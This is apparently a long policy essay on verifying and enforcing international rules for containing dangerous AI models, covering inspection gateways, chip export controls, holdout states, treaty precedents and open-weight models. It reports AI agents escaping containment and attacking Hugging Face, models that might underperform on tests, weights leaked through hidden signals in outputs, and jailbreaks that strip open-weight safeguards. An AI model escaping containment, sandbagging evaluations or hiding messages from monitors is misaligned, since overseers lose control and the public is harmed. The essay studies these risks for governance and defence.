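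Nvidia introduced its tracking tool in 2025, sooner than Scher and Thiergart estimated for location checks, but a tool that can catch smugglers may still not be good enough for a treaty. They assume an opponent that spends billions of dollars on cheating and has physical possession of the chips. For agreements of that kind, Ansari finds that the most necessary methods are also the least mature. He cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread. By then, more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make the second task harder.

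*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, is more optimistic about data centres and says verification could be possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. So far, small groups have done most of the work. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects from August 2026. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a system that repeats declared work on one rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the verification equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo has an interest in the field's success, but even its own account shows how far a one-rack system is from one that could cover a site with 100,000 chips. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, staff at the leading AI companies asked the US government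 to support an international effort to build such tools, which they said the world lacks.

### Does a check on compute also check containment?

An inspector who checks only compute would miss some breaches of a containment rule. Suppose a laboratory tests a model's hacking abilities on 128 chips in a declared data centre, first with no outside connection and then, the next day, with a network cable plugged in. The second test breaks the rule, but the chips do much the same calculations and use about the same amount of electricity both times, so the inspector would approve both.

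Inspectors can see some of the measures that isolate an AI system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union that banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Experts built a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons from their warheads. The paper argues that no comparable instrument can detect in advance whether an AI system will do harm. That is true of the model, but inspectors can still trace the system's cables to see where they go.

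A large training run lasts for weeks, but someone can plug in a cable in a moment, so occasional inspections could easily miss the connection. Suppose an inspector spends eight hours at the site on a random day each month. The inspector will almost certainly be there at some point during a two-month training run, but has only about a 1% chance of being there during a one-hour connection. Detecting such short connections would require continuous monitoring of the boundary with cameras and seals.

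Containment is also much easier to break on a small scale. Training a frontier model may take 100,000 chips, but running a finished one takes far fewer. A model with a terabyte of weights would fit in the memory of 13 H100s, so two ordinary servers with eight chips each would be enough. They would use about 16 kilowatts and fit in a cupboard. Cankaya and colleagues assume that each chip in a large cluster produces 2,000 tokens, or fragments of words, per second. At that rate, 16 chips could run about 640 agents at 50 tokens a second each, close to the 700 or so that attacked Hugging Face.

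This kind of violation therefore takes far too few chips for a satellite to find. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have inspectors monitor clusters of about 16 H100s or more, but they would first have to learn that such a cluster existed. Chip tracking helps a little by making spare chips scarce, but a developer with half a million registered chips could easily claim that 16 of them were doing something else.

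A better approach is to keep the weights from leaving the data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest this as a way to monitor every running copy of a model. Strong security would keep the weights inside one site, which inspectors would watch closely. This works only if inspectors are there before anyone makes a second copy, so the agreement would have to cover a model from the start of its training.

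### What would inspectors have to check?

The inspectors would first need to establish where the box ends by tracing every cable, looking for hidden transmitters and searching people for storage devices. The draft treaty cites a useful precedent from the same missile agreement. For years, inspectors were stationed outside former missile factories. They could weigh and scan departing vehicles, but they could not look inside the trucks or enter the factory. This approach suits containment fairly well because the rule is about what crosses the boundary, although a terabyte drive is much easier to smuggle out than a missile.

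They would then need to measure whatever passes through the permitted openings. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway for the data connections of a large AI site:

1. All traffic between the site and the outside world passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, such as unused fields in its header. It also sends messages out on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can use their timing as a code.
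3. It calculates a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the inspectors. The operator keeps the contents.
4. The inspectors can later pick any hash and require the operator to submit the matching contents to a secure facility, which checks them without showing them to the inspectors.

Optical splitters give each country its own copy of the light signal, so each can check what the other's equipment is doing without having to trust the other's electronics. The researchers expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but they haven't yet tested the full design.

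Some information would still leak. AI outputs vary slightly from run to run, and an operator could use those variations to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A site with 200,000 chips could leak 40 million bits a second this way, enough to send out a terabyte of weights in under three days. At the same rate per chip, a box of 128 chips would take about ten years to leak the weights, but only about half a minute to leak a 100-kilobyte hacking program. So a gateway on a small box could protect the weights quite well, but could not reliably stop short messages.

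The gateway also solves a somewhat different problem from containment. It produces evidence that an operator can't falsify, for inspectors to examine later. The operators in the 2026 escapes weren't trying to deceive anyone, and the models still got out. Such a gateway at OpenAI could have recorded the attack on Hugging Face perfectly without stopping it. A containment rule would need a gateway that blocks everything it doesn't recognise and raises an alarm immediately. Cankaya and colleagues also assume that the site has no other connection to the outside. They describe guaranteeing this as a separate challenge, but it is most of what a containment rule requires.

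*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from MIRI, combines network taps and repeated computation with air gaps, physical monitoring and memory wiping. The aim is still to find out what work the chips did, but the same equipment could help show that a site was isolated.

Finally, the two countries would need to agree on tests, including some to establish whether a model was dangerous enough for the rule to apply. Scher and Thiergart explain how a protected area of a chip could run an agreed test on a secret model and confirm, by comparing hashes, that it was the same model the developer uses elsewhere. But they warn that the science of such tests is immature, and a model might do badly on purpose.

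Other tests would check whether the box holds. Inspectors could run a standard set of escape attempts from inside the box and watch the boundary for anything that got through. They could reasonably start with the UK AI Security Institute's published sandbox tests. The most realistic test would be to let the country's strongest model try to get out, but that would bring foreign inspectors very close to one of the secrets the country most wants to protect.

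### Why would states fear espionage?

Scher and Thiergart think that, in some futures where countries need verification, a model's code and weights could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Even an inspector who never sees the code or weights could learn how many chips a rival has, where they are and how heavily they are used. In a crisis, a country could use the same information to choose targets.

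A containment inspection could also expose security flaws in widely used software and in the box itself. The models that most need a box are good at hacking, and during a test they may discover flaws in such software that nobody else knows about. A foreign inspector who saw the results could take home a list of ways to break into other countries' computers. Tests of the box are also sensitive, because they would show its weak points to a government that might want to steal the model's weights.

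The inspectors' equipment could also weaken containment, because a monitoring device that sends data out of a sealed site creates an opening in the box. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single method can prove a chip is free of tampering by a highly capable state. This is why their gateway sends out only hashes and lets the operator observe each one that leaves.

Technology can reduce the fear that inspections will leak secrets. Lawfare reports a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Everyone involved could inspect a test's code before it ran on private data from several organisations, and the test didn't reveal any organisation's data to the others. As Lawfare points out, nobody can inspect a person the way they can inspect code. A visitor to a laboratory will remember some of what they saw. Checking that an AI is isolated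 requires more visits by people than checking most rules about compute, because somebody has to look behind the server racks.

Neither government has accepted anything like this so far. The main result of a September summit between Trump and Xi was an agreement to set up a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The channel could be valuable, but it passes on only what each side already knows and chooses to share. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* says that the latest version of China's safety framework lists models breaking out of test environments as a risk. The framework is still only guidance, and it gives no independent evaluator a legal right to continuing access while a company trains a model. Giving foreigners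 that access would go far beyond current domestic practice in both China and the United States, where evaluators work inside AI companies by invitation.

The two governments could practise on something less sensitive. Amodo mentions the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured the force of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In an AI equivalent, each country might take a model whose weights are already public and seal it in a small data centre, where inspectors from the other country would try to find a way out. The model would contain no secrets, so each country would risk little more than embarrassment if the inspectors succeeded.

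## What can be done about countries that refuse to join?

A country that stays out of an agreement can turn inspectors away without breaking any promise. Members can still try to limit what it can build, or change what it gains by staying out. The four main ways are refusing to sell it chips, rewarding it for joining, restricting its trade and threatening it.

### Refusing to sell chips

A country without enough advanced chips can't train a frontier model, even if its leaders want to. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, though to protect its own security and its lead rather than to contain AI. The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) explains that Washington bans exports of Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell and Rubin lines, to China. Washington allows sales of the weaker H200 on strict conditions and takes 25% of the proceeds,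 but Beijing is reportedly reluctant to buy.

Export controls could in principle be very effective. Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the United States would have had 31 times as much AI computing power as China if it had banned all exports of its AI chips to China in 2026 and nobody had smuggled any (Expansión, *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd*, 2026).

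Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. It uses two methods. The first adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each one seems to sell, which gives a median of about 700,000. The estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

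Other evidence suggests large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. The research firm SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate, which Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts to as many as 1.5 million chips.

At the speed assumed in the last section, 660,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in under five days. Nobody is likely to gather them all in one place, since many sellers deal in batches of a few hundred. But a determined government would need only a fraction.

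A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad, because American controls long restricted where chips could go but not who could use them. On 16 November 2026 the US Department of Commerce issued a rule to close this gap. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for many shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

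The limit on rented computing power is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A customer who rented that many would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But if each chip can run 40 agents, as in the earlier example, those chips could run 30,000 agents using a finished model. Export controls therefore restrict training much better than they restrict a holdout's use of a model it already has.

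They also give a holdout a strong reason to make its own chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei was aiming to produce about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR processors in 2026. SMIC makes them without the most advanced Dutch machines and discards many more faulty chips than TSMC does. Memory is another bottleneck. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) says that no Chinese company can yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume, although Huawei is shipping some without saying who makes it. Huawei expects its next AI chip in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule.

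Denying China advanced chips probably slows it down, but less so as Chinese factories improve, and an international chip register would not cover those factories unless China joined. Denial also gives China little reason to join an agreement at present. A sanction encourages a holdout to sign only if signing would end the sanction, and China has no agreement it could sign today in exchange for Rubin chips.

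### Rewards for joining

A country that refuses to join still benefits from other countries' caution, because an AI that stays in its box in California can't harm anyone in Shanghai either. To persuade that country to join, members have to offer something it can't get without joining, such as their best models, computing time or a share of the profits.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a global fund to help countries build their AI abilities, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*, he mentioned computing credits as one way to finance such help. Neither proposal requires a country to contain its models, though a treaty could add that condition.

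Access to models would be easy to provide and withdraw. A developer can let a member country use a model over the internet while keeping the weights, and cut the country off if it leaves the agreement. But open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so a country that refused to join would lose only that much progress. A containment rule would also keep the strongest models in a box, and developers couldn't give a hundred governments access to a strictly boxed model.

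Members could encourage other countries to join by giving members first access to what boxed models produce, which might include vaccine designs and repairs for flaws in widely used software. Withholding the repairs from non-members would be risky for everyone, though, because an escaped model could spread through their unrepaired computers.

Rewards should work best on countries with no frontier developer, because they give up very little by joining. A country whose companies expect to earn hundreds of billions of dollars from AI would want far more than a development fund could pay. Competing offers are also a problem. In November 2025 President Xi Jinping promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Chinese officials said could have its headquarters in Shanghai (Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025)). If China and the United States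 each offered chips and models to their own group of countries, a government could join whichever group had the weaker safety rules.

### Trade measures and the ozone treaty

Members can also restrict trade in goods other than chips. The best precedent is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs used in refrigerators. Members had to stop buying these chemicals from non-members and later stop selling to them. They also had to stop importing non-members' products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-members could keep trading if they showed that they were following the rules.

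The effect grows as more countries join. Suppose that obeying the rules would cost a country $2 billion a year, and that losing all its foreign trade in the affected goods would cost it $10 billion. If members account for 10% of that trade, losing their share would cost the country only $1 billion, so staying out is cheaper. Joining becomes cheaper once members account for more than 20%. When the country joins, members then account for a larger share of the trade of every country still outside.

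The Montreal Protocol also offered rewards. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay their costs. Its first budget was $160 million over three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every country in the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

The comparison with AI fails in several places. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for CFCs, and countries did not expect CFCs to give them a military advantage. Scientists could also detect cheating from far away by measuring CFCs in the air, but AI training releases no such chemical. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

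Customs officers would have trouble enforcing a ban on imports made with uncontained AI. Members of the Montreal Protocol considered banning goods, such as electronics, that non-members had made with CFCs but that didn't contain any. They dropped the idea because inspectors couldn't tell these goods from ones made without CFCs. Inspectors would have the same problem with a drug designed by an uncontained AI, because it would look like any other drug.

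Governments have nevertheless started to link AI and trade. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that French President Emmanuel Macron wants countries to make market access conditional on accepting the principles of the Paris Call. In the American rule on rented chips, the Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them. The threat of trade restrictions could be quite persuasive to Malaysia or Thailand. It would be much less so to China or the United States, because most countries couldn't stop trading with either without seriously harming themselves.

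### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that countries will break AI treaties unless somebody threatens force. Its reasons are that armed forces want the dangerous abilities a treaty would restrict, and that each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

They think the great powers already deter each other through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world with AI should expect its rivals to wreck the project first. The rivals have reason to do so whether the state would control its AI or lose control of it, since both outcomes threaten them. They could escalate in stages:

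1. Spies read the developer's messages and watch its staff and buildings.
2. Saboteurs secretly damage the training, for example by making chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces strike the same targets.
5. The conflict widens to many data centres or to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that cyberattacks would usually be enough. They also think a large project would be hard to protect. Data centres above ground can't currently withstand hypersonic missiles, and underground ones could take three to five times as long to build. To keep the standoff stable, they want each side to make clear in advance what it would attack and how, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. That last idea follows a 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their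 missile defences so that each remained vulnerable.

The threat of sabotage matters for containment mainly because it gives other countries leverage to demand inspections. A government that wanted to protect its data centres from sabotage would have a reason to show its rivals that its models were properly boxed.

Critics doubt that such a standoff would be stable. David Abecassis of MIRI argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs clear lines that both sides recognise, and that MAIM doesn't yet have them. *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) doubts that governments could see a rival's progress clearly enough, or count on sabotage to delay it for long.

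The nuclear comparison is weak on this point. Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after an attack that nobody could miss, whereas under MAIM it has to attack first, based on intelligence about what a rival's computers are doing. If the chance of wrongly identifying a dangerous project were 1% each month, the chance of at least one false alarm within five years would be about 45%. Each false alarm could lead one nuclear power to attack another.

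Sabotage may also only delay a country's AI development. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as an example, is thought to have destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009. Iran replaced them and continued its programme.

Containment raises two further difficulties. From outside, a data centre that boxes its model looks the same as one that doesn't, so a country that relied only on satellites and spies might attack the more careful developer. A cyberattack could also break the box, if it opened a connection to a sealed network or switched off the equipment that watches the model. The threat of attack is most believable against a single huge training site, and does little about a finished model running on 16 chips in a cupboard.

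### Nuclear and chemical weapons

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return they could get help with civilian nuclear power. Five countries that already had the weapons kept them and made only a loose promise to negotiate disarmament.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons, although Israel doesn't admit it. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and this prompted the supplier countries to coordinate their export controls. But in 2008 the same suppliers exempted India and allowed civilian nuclear trade with it, which gave India much of the benefit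 of membership without joining.

Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The treaty probably helped a good deal, though American protection also persuaded several allies not to build their own.

Limiting the holdouts to nine countries, the number that have nuclear weapons, might not be enough for AI. Nuclear weapons don't launch themselves, and deterrence has kept governments from using them since 1945. But deterrence can't prevent an accident that a government doesn't expect, and one uncontained AI system could in principle cause a worldwide catastrophe. Model weights are also much easier to copy than plutonium is to produce.

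The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has been more successful at attracting members. It has 193, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. Like the Montreal Protocol, it restricts trade with non-members, and its restrictions cover chemicals that could be used to make weapons. American chemical companies estimated that they could lose about $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, and they lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. By 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all.

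A country that joins a treaty under threat may disarm only partly and then cheat, as Syria did. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after a nerve gas attack near Damascus. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later found that its air force had used nerve gas again in 2017. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another member country, but none has ever done so, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would be embarrassing.

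AI differs from chemical weapons in ways that make it harder to control. Most armed forces had decided that poison gas was not very useful, so they lost little by giving it up. Inspectors can also test a sample for nerve agent, and burning a stockpile of chemicals destroys it permanently.

Across the three treaties, the value of what countries had to give up seems to matter more than the strength of the inspections. The ozone and chemical weapons treaties attracted nearly everyone because members gave up things they could replace or didn't much want, and non-members lost trade. The nuclear treaty asked countries to give up a weapon that might guarantee their survival, and some of those that felt most threatened refused. AI will resemble the nuclear case if governments believe that uncontained AI will win wars. Persuading them should be much easier if they come to believe that it mainly endangers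 whoever builds it.

### How one draft treaty treats non-members

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would limit AI training worldwide through a coalition led by the United States and China. It would use both denial and force against countries that refuse to join.

Non-members would first lose access to compute. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared eight proposals, report that the draft would control exports of AI chips, some other chips and chip-making equipment. It is also the only one of the eight that would stop non-members from renting compute in members' data centres.

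Cutting off a holdout's supply of advanced chips could work well if the coalition were complete enough, because those chips depend on a few companies. The coalition would have to include China, since Huawei could otherwise supply every other holdout. The draft therefore deals with small holdouts much better than with large ones.

An export ban also doesn't remove the chips a country already has. The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, but 10,000 H100s could complete a run of that size in three days. Partly for this reason, the draft allows "protective actions". If there is credible evidence that anyone, member or not, is trying to build superintelligence, members may respond with steps ranging from sanctions to sabotage and military strikes.

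International law makes it hard to act against countries that refuse to join. A treaty doesn't bind a country that hasn't agreed to it, and the UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. To use force legally, members would have to argue that a training run in another country amounted to an armed attack, or persuade the Council to approve it. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto the Council's decisions, so any of them could block a resolution authorising force against it.

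The draft and MAIM therefore both ultimately rely on the threat of military force. The draft specifies beforehand what is forbidden and gives inspectors a role, which should make mistakes less likely than under MAIM, but it requires far more agreement than governments have shown so far.

### Where diplomacy stands

After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China confirmed plans for a dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, including terrorists. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that, shortly before the September summit that set up the dialogue, President Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position.

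Their public positions are further apart on global rules. On 19 November, at a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. He also said that AI had some bad elements that people had to manage very carefully. Xi has called for more laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and says AI should always remain under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts their approaches.

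Xi sounds much more open to an agreement, but his words commit China to very little. He hasn't offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in rules that slow the leader down. Trump's position is a more immediate obstacle, because most people who write about holdouts assume the United States will help pressure them. If other governments agreed on a containment rule without the United States, they could hardly refuse to sell chips to the country whose companies design them. Europe could restrict American AI companies' access to its market, as Macron suggests, or the Netherlands could withhold chip-making machines. Either move would risk an expensive trade war with an ally.

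Guterres nevertheless wants a global agreement soon. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, he called on countries to develop "within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). When he described the call to reporters at the end of the summit, he spoke only of beginning discussions. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the agreement.

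A year is short but not unreasonable for negotiating a first agreement. Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in about nine months and strengthened it repeatedly once scientists and companies knew more. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes detailed inspections, took more than a decade. A framework based on principles could plausibly be ready by the end of 2027, but a containment rule with foreign inspectors would probably take much longer.

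The two powers may find it easiest to start with Bessent's protocol, because both would be at risk if terrorists got hold of a dangerous model. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union likewise found it easier to agree that other countries shouldn't have nuclear weapons than to give up their own.

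## What happens when models are published or become cheap to build?

Bessent's protocol would fail if a developer put a dangerous model online for anyone to download. Several companies regularly publish open-weight models, and the best are only months behind the strongest models on sale. Even if everybody stopped publishing, better training methods would keep lowering the cost of building a model with any given ability. Either way, dangerous abilities would spread beyond the few developers that a containment rule can easily supervise.

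### Why does publishing the weights end containment?

A developer that keeps its weights private can watch how customers use the model, ban some of them, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, publishing the weights permanently removes these options. People can copy the files, pass them on and run them on private machines that nobody monitors, so a shutdown order to the developer wouldn't affect those copies.

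Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often undo this with a little more training. The American standards agency NIST (2026) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It found that the model might resist trick prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models, but warned that people who run such a model themselves can still get round its safeguards.

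Some published models have few safeguards to bypass. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the next version in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM's developer, but SaferAI's results also suggest that GLM's safeguards are weak.

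Once a model is public, each user has to contain their own copy. If 1,000 organisations run a dangerous model and each has a 99.9% chance of keeping it contained for a year, the chance that all of them succeed is 37%. With 10,000 organisations, it is about 1 in 22,000.

A report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, concludes that most people who have the largest open models can't run them (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, takes up 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. This keeps out most hobbyists. But if each chip rents for $5 an hour, eight cost $960 a day, which a criminal group could easily afford.

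Theft ends containment much as publication does, but without the developer's consent. Howard (2023) points out in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that people could get a company's weights through blackmail or bribery. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy a file the size of Kimi K3 in about three and a half hours.

Stolen weights may not spread as far as published ones, because a spy agency would probably keep them to itself. They could still be more dangerous, since a thief can take a model that its developer considers too risky to release. The developer also might not know about the theft, in which case it couldn't warn anyone.

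### How far behind are open-weight models?

One recent calculation puts the best open model about three months behind closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as each open model on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

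The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, so its measured size depends on the date.

In hacking, open models are further behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) presents Epoch AI's estimate of 16 October, which uses an index of cybersecurity tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the index scores. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

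The estimates differ partly because they measure different skills. AISI says that two closed models released in April brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and open models needed time to catch up. The estimates also compare different open models, because Epoch AI made its comparison before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Estimates of how far open models lag also depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds that they are four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. A developer can tune its model to do well on a public test, which may make it look better than it is.

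| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its tests open models have been catching up. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that in a more recent test by the evaluation company Vals, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek completed 73% of the objectives in two simulated break-ins, compared with 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. The difference was larger in the harder break-in, where DeepSeek's model completed 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's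 completed 27.

These estimates all leave out unreleased models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months and very likely have much better models internally. The gap between the best open model and the best model in existence is therefore probably larger than estimated. Someone who steals an unreleased model gets its capabilities without waiting for open models to catch up.

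The time open models take to catch up limits what one company can achieve by containing its own. If a company contains a new model for a year and an open model matches it after six months, everyone else gets six months to prepare. After that, containment protects people only from the company's own model.

### American companies and Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Airbnb uses models from Alibaba in customer support, DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot.

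Price is a large part of the appeal of Chinese open-weight models. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. In August, 60% of American usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That share may be unusually high because OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, but it also leaves out companies that run models on their own machines. Nobody knows how many copies are in use, so a regulator couldn't be sure of containing them all.

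The House report recommends banning Chinese models from federal systems and contracts, and removing them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* adds that the committees want a national programme to produce American open-weight models, with public computing power. Uren finds the report vague about security risks but agrees that the United States needs its own alternatives. American models would make companies less dependent on China, but nobody could withdraw an open-weight American model after its release either.

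The House report also alleges that some Chinese developers used fake accounts to collect answers from American models and then trained their own models on those answers, a technique called distillation. A rule that kept the strongest models in boxes might slow down the developers of open models, because outsiders can't collect answers from a model they can't reach.

### What are open weights good for?

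Hugging Face tried to use American models to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that this meant giving the models large amounts of real attack code, and that the providers' safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

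Closed developers could avoid this problem by approving defenders in advance, and OpenAI has since invited Hugging Face into its private programme for evaluating models. But a small company may not have approval when an attack begins, and it can't wait for an application to go through. Hugging Face also managed with a model several months behind the best, so a rule could allow this kind of defence and still keep the most dangerous models unpublished.

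Open weights also make users less dependent on providers. AISI notes that companies can run these models without sending data to a provider, and that no provider can change or withdraw the copy they rely on. The US government's suspension of access to two Anthropic models in June seems to show that this independence has practical value. In Marginal Revolution's *Aaron Levie on current implicit AI regulation*, Levie expects government control over American models to encourage other countries to build their own AI on open weights.

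Competition brings prices down. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. It also quotes Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, who argues that people can see the flaws in open models and so fix them. Some safety research also requires the weights. But developers usually keep the training data secret, which limits this scrutiny, and a repaired version doesn't replace the copies people already have.

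Howard has a more fundamental objection to restricting models. He argues that if only a few companies have full access to very powerful AI, they could become more powerful than any state, and everyone else will try to steal the weights or train their own. He would regulate harmful uses and leave development alone, because he thinks a model can't do harm until somebody uses it. The escapes of 2026 weaken this argument, because the models did harm while developers were testing them. His worry about concentrated power is harder to answer, and a containment rule would concentrate power further if it let a few companies internally use models that nobody else could have.

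### How quickly does a given ability become cheaper?

Cheaper chips and better algorithms often arrive together, but they affect a compute threshold differently. Cheaper chips reduce the price of each operation, so more developers can afford to cross a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the threshold still applies to them. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed to train a model with a given ability, so a developer can build the same model without reaching the threshold.

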